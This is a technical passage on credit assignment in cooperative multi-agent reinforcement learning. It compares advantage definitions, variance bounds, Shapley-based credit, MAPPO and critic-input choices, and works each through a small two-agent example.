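Zhao and colleagues use a method that does not order the agents. Their network first computes a vector that represents a shared plan, and all agents then choose at the same time, independently given that vector. When the vector is part of the state, averages over separate policies are valid again.

### The variance of the joint advantage

The variance of the joint advantage shows how much the expected return depends on which joint action the team happens to draw. Kuba and colleagues prove that it splits as neatly as the advantage itself:

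Var A(s, a) = E[A(s, a₁)²] + E[A(s, a₂ | a₁)²] + … + E[A(s, aₙ | a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)²]

Squaring the sum in the lemma produces these squares and the products of different agents' terms. For example, once the actions of agents 1 to 4 are known, agent 2's term is a fixed number and agent 5's term averages to zero, so their product averages to zero. The same holds for every other pair, so only the squares remain in the average.

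This generalizes the earlier split of 11 into 1 and 10 in the two-agent game. Agent 1's term is +1 or −1, so its share is 1. Agent 2's term is +4, −4, −2 or +2 with equal probability, so its share is (16 + 16 + 4 + 4) / 4 = 10. The shares also depend on the order, and if agent 2 comes first, its share is 1 and agent 1's is 10.

Kuba and colleagues also derive an upper bound that does not depend on the order. It replaces each agent's sequential term with its counterfactual advantage:

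Var A(s, a) ≤ Σᵢ E[A(s, aᵢ | a₋ᵢ)²]

For independent agents, an agent's sequential term is its counterfactual advantage averaged over the actions of the agents after it. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so replacing the sequential terms with counterfactual advantages cannot decrease the sum of their mean squares. In the two-agent game, each agent's counterfactual advantage is +4, −4, −2 or +2 with equal probability, so the bound is 10 + 10 = 20. If no agent's counterfactual advantage exceeds ε in absolute value, the variance of the joint advantage is at most nε². Kuba and colleagues use this bound to limit the extra variance of the gradient estimate.

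In probability theory this is the Efron–Stein inequality, which *The Efron-Stein inequality for identically distributed pairs* (2026) attributes to Efron and Stein (1981) and Steele (1986). *Introduction to Concentration Inequalities* (2019) proves it from the same telescoping differences. An equivalent version uses half the average squared change in the result when one variable at a time is redrawn. If agent 1 redraws its action, the action changes half the time, and the reward then changes by 8 or 4, depending on agent 2's action. Half the average squared change is ½ · ½ · (64 + 16) / 2 = 10, as before.

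*A Bernstein-type inequality for functions of bounded interaction* (2017) adds a lower bound, the sum of the variances of the marginal advantages. In the two-agent game, this sum is 1 + 1 = 2, so the three quantities satisfy 2 ≤ 11 ≤ 20.

The gaps between the two bounds and the total variance come from the interaction between the agents. Subtracting both marginal advantages from the joint advantage leaves +3 when the agents match and −3 when they do not, so the remainder has variance 9. The total variance of 11 is therefore 1 + 1 + 9. The lower bound leaves out the interaction, and the upper bound counts it twice, once for each agent. With n agents, the upper bound counts an interaction among k agents k times, so it can overstate the variance by a factor of up to n. The upper bound is exact when the agents do not interact.

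Correlated policies break both bounds. When agent 2 copies agent 1, the joint advantage is +2 or −2 and its variance is 4. The exact split still works with conditional expectations, and gives 4 + 0. But given either agent's action, the other has only one possible action, so both counterfactual advantages are zero and the supposed upper bound is 0. The marginal advantages each have a variance of 4, so the supposed lower bound is 8.

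Statisticians face the same difficulty when they divide the uncertainty in a model's output among its inputs. According to *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026), when the inputs depend on one another, the usual decomposition is no longer unique and its indices no longer represent percentages of the variance.

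## Competing definitions of a single agent's advantage

Papers use the term "local advantage" for different quantities. Kuba and colleagues use it for the counterfactual advantage, which fixes the actions of all teammates. *Local Advantage Networks for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Dec-POMDPs* (Avalos, Reymond and colleagues, 2021) uses it for the gap in value between an action and the agent's best action, based only on what that agent has observed. Other methods divide the joint advantage among the agents.

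The choice of definition can change the sign of an agent's advantage. When both agents in the two-agent game play R, the joint advantage is +1, but agent 1's marginal advantage for playing R is −1 and its counterfactual advantage is +2.

### Marginal, sequential and counterfactual advantages

Three of the definitions differ only in which teammates' actions they fix. In the table, x stands for the actions of the agents before agent i in a chosen order, and a₋ᵢ stands for the actions of all of agent i's teammates.

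| Advantage of agent i | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Q(s, aᵢ) − V(s) | How good is this action if the teammates behave as they usually do? |
| Sequential | Q(s, x, aᵢ) − Q(s, x) | How much does this action add to the choices of the agents before it? |
| Counterfactual | Q(s, a) − Q(s, a₋ᵢ) | Given what all the teammates did, was this action better than the agent's average one? |

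The first agent in an order has no predecessors, so its sequential advantage is its marginal advantage. The last agent has all its teammates before it, so its sequential advantage is its counterfactual advantage.

For the joint action (R,R), the two agents' marginal advantages sum to −2 and their counterfactual advantages sum to +4, while the joint advantage is +1. The decomposition lemma gives the correct total because it adds one agent's marginal advantage to the other agent's counterfactual advantage.

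The mismatch comes from the interaction between the agents. The joint advantage of (R,R) is the sum of −1 for each agent's R and +3 for the match. Each agent's marginal advantage leaves out the +3, while each agent's counterfactual advantage includes all of it.

The two values for agent 1's R are consistent because they apply to different partner behavior. The value is −1 against a partner who plays L half the time, because R is then the worse choice, and +2 once the partner has played R, because agent 1's R is then the better choice.

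"Local" can also refer to the information available to an agent. In the independent actor-critic method that Foerster and colleagues use as a comparison, each agent learns its own critic from its own history. One version subtracts the critic's average value over the agent's actions from its value for the chosen action. This is a marginal advantage with the agent's history in place of the state. IPPO, which runs a separate copy of PPO for each agent, also uses a marginal advantage.

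### Equal expected gradients, unequal noise

At the current policy, all these definitions give the same expected gradient. To see why, fix agent i's action aᵢ and let x now stand for the actions of any set of its teammates. On average over x,

E[A(s, aᵢ | x)] = E[Q(s, x, aᵢ)] − E[Q(s, x)] = Q(s, aᵢ) − V(s).

Q(s, x, aᵢ) already averages over the teammates outside the set, so averaging it over x leaves only aᵢ fixed. Q(s, x) also averages over agent i's own action, so averaging it over x leaves no action fixed. The first average minus the second is the marginal advantage, whichever teammates are in the set. The joint advantage has the same mean, as shown earlier.

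Two signals that have the same mean given each of agent i's actions produce the same expected gradient, as the joint and marginal advantages do. The proof requires the agents to act independently, because otherwise the distribution of x would change with aᵢ.

The signals differ in how much they vary around that mean. For agent 1 in the two-agent game:

| Signal | (L,L) | (L,R) | (R,L) | (R,R) | Mean square | Variance of gradient estimate |
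|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | +5 | −3 | −3 | +1 | 11 | 40 |
| Counterfactual | +4 | −2 | −4 | +2 | 10 | 36 |
| Marginal | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The counterfactual advantage removes only the noise that comes from agent 2's choice alone, which is 1 of the 11. The reduction is small here because the interaction accounts for 9, but it can be large in a bigger team. If ten agents each add +1 or −1 to the reward with equal probability and do not interact, the mean square is 10 for the joint advantage and 1 for the counterfactual advantage.

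With the counterfactual advantage, Kuba and colleagues' bound on the extra variance of the gradient estimate depends on the agent's own largest counterfactual advantage and no longer grows with the number of teammates. That advantage can still be large, for example when one agent can undo its teammates' mistakes with a single action.

The marginal signal looks ideal in the table only because the table assumes that its values are already known. When agent 1 plays L, the team receives either 8 or 0, so agent 1 has to average the rewards from many rounds to learn the expected value of 4. It also has to learn a new value whenever agent 2 changes its policy. Learning the marginal advantage from experience therefore moves the noise from the policy update to the critic.

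The equality of the gradients also assumes exact values, but learned critics can make different errors for different signals. The equality can fail after the first update on a batch, because PPO's clipping treats positive and negative advantages differently. Suppose agent 1 has already raised its probability of L past the clipping limit. Clipping then removes the gradient from samples of L with a positive advantage, but not from those with a negative one. With the marginal advantage, every sample of L has +1, so none contributes a gradient. With the joint advantage, half of the samples have −3, and these push the probability of L back down.

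### Difference rewards and the aristocrat utility

Foerster and colleagues based the counterfactual advantage on an older idea, the difference reward:

Dᵢ = r(s, a) − r(s, a₋ᵢ, cᵢ)

The difference reward Dᵢ compares the team's reward with the reward the team would have received if agent i had taken a default action cᵢ. Agent i's choice does not affect that second reward, so a change of action that raises Dᵢ raises the team's reward by the same amount. In (R,R), agent 1's difference reward is 0 if the default is R and +4 if the default is L. With either default, agent 1's difference reward is 4 higher for R than for L when its partner plays R.

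Wolpert and Tumer (2001), in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, set out to design a private payoff for each member of a large system so that the members together maximise a "world utility". They wanted any move that raises a member's payoff to raise the world utility too, and they wanted the payoff to depend mainly on that member's own moves. A shared reward meets the first condition but not the second. Wolpert and Tumer compare it to stock options, which give employees of a large company an incentive to help but little information about how their own work affects the share price.

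A payoff has the first property if it equals the world utility minus a term that does not depend on the player's own move. Of these terms, the expected world utility given everyone else's moves is the best for the second property, under approximations that Wolpert and Tumer describe as usually benign. They named the resulting payoff the aristocrat utility because it compares a player's action with the average action. In a one-step game, this payoff is the counterfactual advantage.

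Tumer and Wolpert (2003), in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, tested the aristocrat utility on a selection problem. Each of 100 agents decided whether to include one inaccurate measuring device in a set, and the goal was to bring the average error of the chosen devices close to zero. Over 200 time steps, agents that learned from the aristocrat utility did best, a simple greedy search came second, and agents that learned from the shared reward had difficulty learning and did worst. With 1,000 agents, the aristocrat utility outperformed the greedy search by a factor of twenty.

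The aristocrat utility causes problems for a learner that stores a value for each action, because the average that the utility subtracts depends on the agent's own action probabilities, which change as the agent learns. Wolpert and Tumer call this the self-consistency problem. Suppose agent 2 always plays L and agent 1 plays L with probability p. The average reward is 8p, so agent 1's aristocrat utility for L is 8 − 8p. As p rises from 1/2 to 1, this utility falls from 4 to 0, although the reward for L stays at 8.

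One way around this is to subtract a term that does not depend on the player's probabilities. In the wonderful life utility, this term is the shared reward recomputed with the player's move replaced by a fixed one, often a "null" move that amounts to removing the player. This is the difference reward again. The agents in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* use it to choose which of seven nights to visit a bar. Unlike the shared reward, the wonderful life utility can be computed without information about all seven nights. Wolpert and Tumer found that a fixed move close to the player's average move usually works better than the null move. The average itself may not be a legal move, for example when it consists of a third of each of three actions.

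Policy gradients do not have the self-consistency problem. Foerster and colleagues point out that the subtracted average is then a baseline, so it contributes nothing to the expected gradient even though it changes with the policy. They also replace the immediate reward with the joint action-value, which includes later rewards. A learned critic estimates the values of the actions the agent did not take, so their method needs neither a default action nor extra simulations.

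### Shapley credit

Counterfactual advantages may not sum to the joint advantage. Sequential advantages do, but they depend on the order of the agents. The Shapley value, a 1953 rule for dividing a group's gains among its members, avoids both problems. Applied to advantages, it averages each agent's sequential advantage over all n! orderings of the n agents.

The average simplifies because an agent's sequential advantage depends only on which teammates come before it. Let C be a set of c teammates. Its members can come before agent i in c! different orders, and the remaining n − c − 1 teammates can follow in (n − c − 1)! orders. Agent i's credit is therefore

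φᵢ(s, a) = Σ [c! (n − c − 1)! / n!] · A(s, aᵢ | a_C), summed over all sets C of teammates,

where a_C are the actions of the agents in C. With two agents, this is half the marginal advantage plus half the counterfactual one. Both agents get (−1 + 2) / 2 = +0.5 in (R,R), which adds up to the joint advantage of +1. In (L,R), agent 1 gets −0.5 and agent 2 gets −2.5, which adds up to −3.

The Shapley value divides the whole joint advantage among the agents without favouring any order. The credits always add up to the joint advantage because the terms in every order do. Each term in the average has the marginal advantage as its mean given the agent's own action, so the expected gradient is again the same. In the two-agent game, agent 1's credit contains all of its own part and half of the interaction, so its mean square is 1 + 9/4 = 3.25.

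A policy gradient, however, requires only that credits have the right mean for each of an agent's actions, not that they add up. The marginal and counterfactual advantages meet this requirement with less computation. Computing Shapley credits for a team of 17 means averaging over about 356 trillion orders of the agents. Grouping the orders by which agents come before a given agent still leaves 65,536 terms per agent, and evaluating the whole team takes 131,072 subset action-values for a single joint action. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) divides the credit for an outcome among T successive actions instead of among agents, so the computation grows in the same way, with T! orders or 2ᵀ subsets.

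Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the computational complexity from factorial to polynomial by sampling subsets at each time step. They report better results than earlier methods in StarCraft II, with the largest margins on the harder maps. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment* objects that sampling loses some of the Shapley value's properties, such as equal credit for agents that contribute equally.

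Li and colleagues also give the agents outside a subset a default action, whereas the definition above averages over their policies. This can change the direction of learning. If R is the default in the two-agent game, agent 1's R always gets a credit of 0. Its L gets +2 when agent 2 plays L and −4 when agent 2 plays R, an average of −1. A policy gradient that used these credits would make L less likely, although L earns 2 more than R on average. Difference rewards also use default actions but do not have this flaw, because they keep the teammates' actual actions.

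SQDDPG, a method from 2020, trains a network to predict how much an agent adds to a group. Li and colleagues criticise it for assuming that agents act one after another, which is often unrealistic. *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes the instability of Shapley-based methods to the large number of group values they have to learn.

Ding, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment*, worry that an agent may go without enough reward for a long time if the algorithm misjudges its contribution. They therefore divide half of the team's value equally among the agents and the other half according to their Shapley values. They report better results than existing methods on three benchmarks with continuous actions.

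Their proof that no group of agents would do better on its own assumes a convex game, in which an agent never adds less to a larger group than to a smaller one. With policy-averaged values, the two-agent game violates this assumption when the agents fail to coordinate, as in (L,R), where agent 1's L adds +1 on its own but −2 once agent 2's R is fixed.

Some methods are named after the Shapley value but don't average over the orders in which agents could join the team. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) assigns credit in teams of language-model agents by masking one agent's part of the record and measuring how much the reward drops. This takes one comparison per agent and is in effect a difference reward. It corresponds to the agent's contribution when it joins last, so the credits need not add up to the team's total.

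### Groups of agents and MACA

Sometimes it is more useful to assign credit to a group of agents than to a single agent. In an example from *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, three warehouse robots carry a fridge together while a fourth does nothing. Changing one carrier's action shows that carrier's contribution given what the other two do, but not the contribution of all three together.

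The paper's method, MACA, therefore averages over the actions of a group G that includes agent i and keeps everyone else's actions fixed:

A_G(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a₋G)

Here a₋G are the actions of the agents outside the group. This advantage measures what the group added, given what the others did. It is the counterfactual advantage when the group is agent i alone and the joint advantage when the group is the whole team.

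MACA uses three groups for each agent: the agent alone, the whole team, and the agent together with the teammates most closely related to it. MACA finds these teammates using attention weights, which show how strongly the critic's network links one agent's observations to another's. Teammates with weights above a threshold join the third group, so its membership can change from state to state.

The final baseline is a weighted average of the three baselines. None of them depends on agent i's own action, so the combination leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The policy gradient cannot train the weights, so MACA uses an evolutionary search that favours weights leading to larger increases in return.

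To compute each baseline in a single pass, MACA gives its critic the agents' average actions. This produces the correct average value if the critic is linear in the actions, so MACA uses a linear final layer. But a layer that is linear in all the agents' actions together adds up one term per agent in a given state, and no such sum can represent the two-agent game. In the paper's tests, replacing the linear layer with a more flexible transformer decoder lowered the win rate from 87.0% to 84.0% on one StarCraft task and from 75.8% to 64.7% on another.

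The experiments cover five SMAC tasks and six SMACv2 tasks, with five training runs of each method on each task. MACA had the highest average win rate on all six SMACv2 tasks. On the three SMACv2 tasks with ten agents per side, it won 75.8%, 75.0% and 62.9% of games, while MAPPO won 53.0%, 40.0% and 39.8%. The results on SMAC were closer, and several methods won nearly every game on some maps.

MACA's critic has a different architecture from MAPPO's, so that comparison does not isolate the effect of the advantage. A second set of experiments keeps MACA's critic and removes baselines:

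| Baselines in use | Win rate on 5m_vs_6m (SMAC) | Win rate on protoss_10_vs_10 (SMACv2) |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 87.0% | 75.8% |
| Whole team and related group | 78.1% | 61.9% |
| Whole team and single agent | 75.0% | 52.5% |
| Related group and single agent | 70.0% | 65.0% |
| Whole team only | 79.2% | 55.8% |
| Related group only | 70.6% | 59.2% |
| Single agent only | 0.9% | 0.3% |

The whole-team version is close to MAPPO with MACA's critic, and its win rates are only a few points above MAPPO's. Most of the improvement therefore comes from combining the baselines. The ranking of the partial versions is less certain because some results varied widely between runs; on the SMACv2 task, the whole-team version had a standard deviation of 15 points.

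With exact values, every row would have the same expected gradient. In the two-agent game, mixing the whole-team baseline equally with the single-agent one would raise the mean square from 10 to 10.25, so MACA's gains are unlikely to come from reducing that kind of noise. They may come from combining several imperfect estimates. The near-zero win rates in the last row also suggest problems with the learned values.

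### Advantages measured from the best action

All the advantages so far compare an action with an average. Methods based on Q-learning, which learns the value of always choosing the action that looks best, compare each action with the best one instead. The advantage is therefore zero for the best action and negative or zero for all others, and its magnitude is how much the agent loses by not choosing the best action. The general definition, Q − V, still applies, because V equals the best action's Q-value when the policy always takes that action.

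Dueling networks, introduced in 2016, apply this idea to a single agent. One part of the network estimates the value of the state, another estimates the advantage of each action, and their sum is Q. Avalos and colleagues explain that the two may be easier to learn separately. But Q alone does not determine the two parts, since adding 5 to the value and subtracting 5 from every advantage gives the same sum. Forcing the best action's advantage to be zero would make the split unique, but it makes learning worse in practice. The usual solution is to subtract the mean advantage over all actions from each advantage, which shifts them all by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged.

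QPLEX extended the approach to teams in 2020. Each agent has its own action-value Qᵢ, from which QPLEX takes the agent's best value Vᵢ and the advantage Aᵢ = Qᵢ − Vᵢ. Amato gives the formula that combines them, here without the histories:

Q(s, a) = Σᵢ [Vᵢ(s) + λᵢ(s, a) Aᵢ(s, aᵢ)]

If every agent takes its own best action, all the advantages are zero and Q is the sum of the Vᵢ. Any other choice can only lower Q, because the weights λᵢ are always positive. The agents can therefore find the best joint action separately, each by maximising its own advantage.

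The weights may depend on the whole joint action, which lets QPLEX represent interactions. In the two-agent game, suppose each agent has Vᵢ = 4 and advantages of 0 for L and −1 for R. (L,L) then has the correct value of 8. In (L,R) and (R,L), a weight of 8 for the agent that plays R gives 8 − 8 = 0. In (R,R), a weight of 2 for each agent gives 8 − 2 − 2 = 4.

Because of this flexibility, only the ranking of an agent's actions has a fixed meaning in QPLEX. The size of an advantage does not measure the agent's contribution, since the joint values would be the same if R had an advantage of −2 and all the weights were half as large.

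Local Advantage Networks (LAN), the method of Avalos and colleagues, does not learn a joint Q at all. It adds an advantage that depends only on an agent's own history τᵢ to a value that all agents share:

Q̃ᵢ(s, τ, aᵢ) = V(s, τ) + Aᵢ(τᵢ, aᵢ)

The shared value V uses the full state and the histories τ of all agents. After each step, LAN moves Q̃ᵢ towards the reward plus the discounted value of Q̃ᵢ for the agent's best next action. This trains V and the advantages together. After training, LAN discards V, and each agent takes the action with the largest Aᵢ. In theory the largest advantage is zero, but Avalos and colleagues do not enforce this because doing so also harmed learning in their tests.

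LAN's advantage describes the best response to the teammates' current behaviour, so it averages over their actions as the marginal advantage does. If the partner in the two-agent game plays L half the time, L is worth 4 and R is worth 2, so R has an advantage of −2. If the partner rarely plays L, R becomes the best response, so LAN's agents can still settle on (R,R). QPLEX fits the joint rewards and would rank L first for both agents if its data include (L,L) and it fits them well.

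Avalos and colleagues compared the methods on SMAC's 14 maps after two million training steps. Averaged over the maps, the median win rate was 77% for LAN, 67% for QPLEX and 60% for QMIX. Agents that learned their own Q independently, without the shared value, reached 30%. Almost all of LAN's lead over QPLEX came from two maps, where LAN won about 90% and 40% of games and QPLEX won few or none.

On both maps, LAN's agents learned to sacrifice one unit by sending it to lure the enemy away from the rest of the team. Avalos and colleagues suggest that the shared value made this strategy easier to discover, because that value includes the rewards the team earns after the unit dies. LAN's value network stays small as the team grows. On a map with 27 agents, it had 111,000 parameters, compared with 709,000 in the network that QPLEX uses to combine the agents' values.

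## Estimating the joint advantage from experience

All these definitions use values that an algorithm has to learn. The joint advantage is the easiest to estimate because it requires only the observed rewards and a critic for V.

### The TD error as an estimate

Suppose the team takes joint action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. If V̂ is the critic's estimate of V, the temporal-difference (TD) error is

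δ = r + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s).

With an exact critic, its average over the possible next states is the joint advantage:

E[δ | s, a] = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − V(s) = Q(s, a) − V(s) = A(s, a)

*An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) therefore treats δ as a sample of the advantage, so the algorithm doesn't have to learn the joint Q. A critic for Q takes the joint action as an input and has to be accurate even for combinations the team rarely tries, whereas a critic for V outputs one number per state, however many agents there are. In the two-agent game, V is 3 and no state follows, so the TD error after (L,R) is 0 − 3 = −3, which matches the table of joint advantages.

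Learned critics make errors. If e(s) = V̂(s) − V(s), then

E[δ | s, a] = A(s, a) + γ E[e(s′) | s, a] − e(s).

The error for the present state, e(s), is the same for every action, so it acts like a baseline: it can add noise but does not change the expected gradient. The error for the next state depends on the action, and it biases the gradient towards joint actions that lead to states whose value the critic overestimates.

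### Longer estimates and GAE

An estimate that includes more of the observed rewards relies less on the critic. The n-step estimate is

Âₙ = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿV̂(sₙ) − V̂(s₀) = δ₀ + γδ₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹δₙ₋₁.

The two forms are equal because the intermediate values cancel, as in the performance difference lemma. The action-dependent error now comes from the state n steps later, and discounting multiplies it by γⁿ.

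Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), from *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), avoids choosing a single n. It averages the estimates of all lengths and gives the n-step one a weight of (1 − λ)λⁿ⁻¹. The TD error k steps ahead appears in every estimate longer than k steps, and the weights of those estimates add up to λᵏ, so

Â = δ₀ + γλδ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …

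With λ = 0 this is the TD error, and with λ = 1 it is the whole observed return minus V̂(s₀).

Take an episode of two steps with rewards 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.9, and estimated values of 0.5 and 0.6 for the two states. The TD errors are

δ₀ = 0 + 0.9 · 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.04 and δ₁ = 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

The advantage estimate for the first joint action is 0.04 + 0.9 · λ · 0.4, which gives 0.04 at λ = 0, 0.382 at λ = 0.95 and 0.40 at λ = 1.

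The best estimate depends on how much the final reward varies between episodes. If the team always gets 1 from the second state, the critic's 0.6 is too low by 0.4. The one-step estimate then undervalues the first action by 0.36, while the estimate with λ = 0.95 undervalues it by only 0.018. If the team instead gets 1 in 60% of episodes and 0 in the rest, the critic's 0.6 is exact, and the one-step estimate is 0.04 every time. With λ = 1, the estimate is 0.40 after a success and −0.50 after a failure, which also averages 0.04 but has a standard deviation of 0.44.

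Setting λ to 0.95 lowers that deviation only to 0.42, because the episode is short. In longer episodes, the same λ removes much more noise. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, a TD error 12 steps ahead has less than half the weight of the first, and one 50 steps ahead has less than 5%.

The later terms are especially noisy for a team. If the critic is exact, each later TD error averages zero given what happened before it, so it adds only noise. Part of that noise is the joint advantage of the agents' joint action at that step, and its variance can grow with the number of agents. A large λ therefore tends to add more noise in a large team, though a small λ does not help if the critic is poor.

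### MAPPO

MAPPO combines GAE with PPO's clipping. The team plays with its current policies, the algorithm computes one advantage estimate Â per time step from a centralised critic, and each agent then takes several gradient steps to increase

min(wᵢ Â, clip(wᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â),

where wᵢ is the agent's own importance ratio. Every agent gets the same Â. The original paper writes the advantage with a subscript for the agent, but Amato points out that the subscript makes no difference in general, since the agents share the rewards and the critic.

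The critic learns by regression on the observed returns, though TD targets also work. In the two-step episode, the returns are 0.9 for the first state and 1 for the second, so both estimates go up. An optional clip slows the critic's learning. The loss is then the larger of two squared errors, one for the new prediction and one for the new prediction clipped to within ε of the old one. With ε = 0.2, once the prediction for the second state has risen from 0.6 to 0.8, the same data cannot push it higher.

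*The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (2021) made the method popular. Many researchers believed PPO needed far more data than off-policy methods, which can reuse old experience. The paper reported strong results with little tuning on four test beds: simple particle worlds, SMAC, Google Research Football and the card game Hanabi. PPO-based methods often matched or beat off-policy ones in both final return and data efficiency. According to Amato, MAPPO and IPPO typically perform similarly, although MAPPO could do better with hand-picked features for its critic.

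By 2025–2026 MAPPO had become a standard baseline, and newer methods usually beat it in the papers that introduced them, as MACA did on SMACv2. In *Generalized Per-Agent Advantage Estimation for Multi-Agent Policy Optimization*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) trained every method for ten million steps, with five runs per task. MAPPO beat both QMIX and VDN on five of six SMAX tasks. On the SMACv2 task with five units, it won 75.2% of games, against 59.5% for QMIX and 39.4% for VDN. The paper's per-agent version of GAE beat MAPPO on all twelve tasks in SMAX and MABrax. Without reuse of old data, its lead on SMAX was 1 to 11 percentage points.

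Win rates from different papers are hard to compare. MAPPO won 3.1% of games on the SMAX version of 5m_vs_6m, while the whole-team variant of MACA, which is closely related to MAPPO, won 79.2% on the SMAC map of the same name. SMAX is only an approximate rebuild of SMAC, and the papers used different implementations.

The shared advantage also cannot single out an agent that makes a mistake. Kim and colleagues showed this on a SMAX task with three agents by making one of them stop with a probability of 5%. GAE gave all three agents the same advantage, so it penalised the agent that stopped exactly as much as its teammates.

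### Choosing the critic's input

When agents do not observe the whole state, the critic can receive an agent's own history, the joint history of all agents, the state, or the joint history together with the state. Lyu and colleagues compare these options for critics that supply Q-values to the policy gradient, assuming that the critics are exact:

| Critic's input | Expected gradient | Variance of the gradient estimate |
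|---|---|---|
| Agent's own history | Correct | Lowest of the three history-based critics |
| Joint history | Correct | At least as high as with the agent's own history |
| Joint history and state | Correct | At least as high as with the joint history |
| State only | Can be biased | If unbiased, at least as high as with the joint history |

A centralised critic can give the gradient estimate a higher variance than a local critic does, because its values vary with what the teammates see and do, while a local critic's values are already averaged over that. In the two-agent game, replacing the joint values with the local ones (4 for L and 2 for R) lowers the variance of the estimate from 76 to 36.

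Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a thought experiment to show that hidden observations have the same effect. Each of two agents receives a random binary observation that the other cannot see. An agent earns r if its action matches the other's observation and −r if it does not. Neither agent can do better than guess, so a local critic always gives a value of 0. A critic with the joint history correctly gives r for a right guess and −r for a wrong one. The two are equally likely, so its values have a variance of r², which comes from information the agent cannot act on.

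This result need not carry over to MAPPO, whose critic supplies V while the reward comes from experience. Suppose agent 2 observes a number x, either +10 or −10 with equal probability, and agent 1 does not. The team's reward is x, plus 1 if agent 1 plays L, which it does half the time. The variance of agent 1's gradient estimate then depends on how the algorithm uses the critic:

| Critic's input | Critic supplies Q | Critic supplies V for the TD error |
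|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's own history | 1 | 400 |
| Joint history | 401 | 0 |

Whether centralisation adds noise depends on both the estimator and the critic's input. The joint critic introduces x into the update when it supplies Q, but subtracts the x already in the reward when it is used as a baseline.

A critic that receives only the state has a more serious problem. Two joint histories can leave the agents with the same beliefs about the state but lead them to act differently afterwards. The true values of the two histories then differ, but averaging state values over those beliefs gives both the same value.

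Lyu and colleagues work this out for Dec-Tiger, in which two agents face two doors, one with a tiger behind it. Each round of listening gives the team a reward of −2, and each agent hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. The team gets 20 if both agents open the safe door, −50 if both open the tiger's door and −100 if they open different doors. Suppose both agents listen twice and then open the door that their own observations favour, or a random one if the observations conflict. The average reward for opening the doors is −12.175, so the value at the start is −4 − 12.175 = −16.175.

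A state-only critic gives −18.175 instead. The tiger's position does not indicate how often the agents have already listened. They listen on two of every three steps, so the critic's equation includes a two-thirds chance of listening again after each round. This gives an average of three rounds, with a total penalty of 6 instead of 4.

The error is much larger once the agents have good evidence. If both have heard the tiger on the left twice, listening once more and then opening the right door is worth about 17.9. (Lyu and colleagues give 19.93, which leaves out the penalty for listening.) The state-only critic still gives −18.175.

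Amato calls state-only critics unsound in partially observable problems for this reason. In Dec-Tiger, such a critic has only two values, one for each position of the tiger, while the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. The value should rise as the agents repeatedly hear the tiger on the same side, but a state-only critic cannot represent this change. Listening therefore never seems worth its negative reward, and the agents learn to guess which door to open. Giving the critic the history as well as the state removes the bias, because averaging its values over the possible states gives the correct value of the history.

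In experiments by Lyu and colleagues, critics with local and joint histories differed less than the theory might suggest, and performed about equally on most tasks, including SMAC. The joint-history critic was less stable on a few tasks, such as Dec-Tiger, where its agents also stopped listening and opened an agreed door on the first step. In Capture Target, where agents have to catch a moving target at the same time, the joint-history critic did worse than the local one as the grid grew to 12 × 12.

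Critics given both history and state performed about as well as the other critics on most tasks and clearly better in Predator and Prey. Lyu and colleagues recommend them as the default for an unfamiliar task, even though in theory they have the highest variance. The theory assumes exact critics, but in practice critics have to be learned. A local critic is the hardest to learn because its targets change with teammates it cannot observe.

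Ease of learning is also the main reason practitioners still use state-only critics. A state is usually compact, and the network does not have to learn which parts of a long history matter. Foerster and colleagues' counterfactual method, COMA, set the precedent, and this choice rarely hurts performance on the popular benchmarks. In SMAC, units too far away for an agent to see seldom affect what it should do, so the bias is small. When Lyu and colleagues trained COMA with different critics, the state-only version did best in most of the SMAC scenarios they tested.

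The bias can even help by accident. In Move Box, two agents can push a heavy box to a near target for 10 points or a far one for 100. Agents trained with history-only critics pushed the box to the near target, while those trained with a state-only critic reached the far one.

Readers cannot tell from an algorithm's name which input its critic received. For example, Lyu and colleagues describe MAPPO's critic as using both history and state, whereas Amato criticises the original MAPPO paper for using state-based critics.

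### Group averages for teams of language models

For a team of language models, a centralised critic is another large network to train. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) calls such critics expensive and unstable at this scale. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a single-agent method, does without one. It samples several episodes of the same task and uses their mean return in place of V. *Dr. MAS* (2026) gives the version for a team. If episode i has return Rⁱ, and the returns of the N episodes in the group have mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

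Âⁱ = (Rⁱ − μ) / σ,

and every output of every agent in episode i receives this advantage.

Suppose a group of four rounds of the two-agent game contains each joint action once. The mean is 3, which equals V, and the standard deviation is 3.32. The estimated advantages are 1.51 for (L,L), −0.90 for each of the mixed pairs and 0.30 for (R,R), which are the joint advantages divided by 3.32. But if the group contains (L,L) twice, (L,R) once and (R,R) once, the mean is 5, and (R,R) gets a negative advantage although its true advantage is +1, a kind of error that is common in small groups.

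The mean μ includes the episode's own return, so it is not strictly independent of the agents' actions. This makes the expected step slightly smaller but doesn't change its direction, because Rⁱ − μ equals (N − 1)/N times the difference between Rⁱ and the mean return of the other episodes. Dividing by σ has a larger effect, because it gives extra weight to tasks on which the returns barely differ. A group whose returns are all equal provides no signal.

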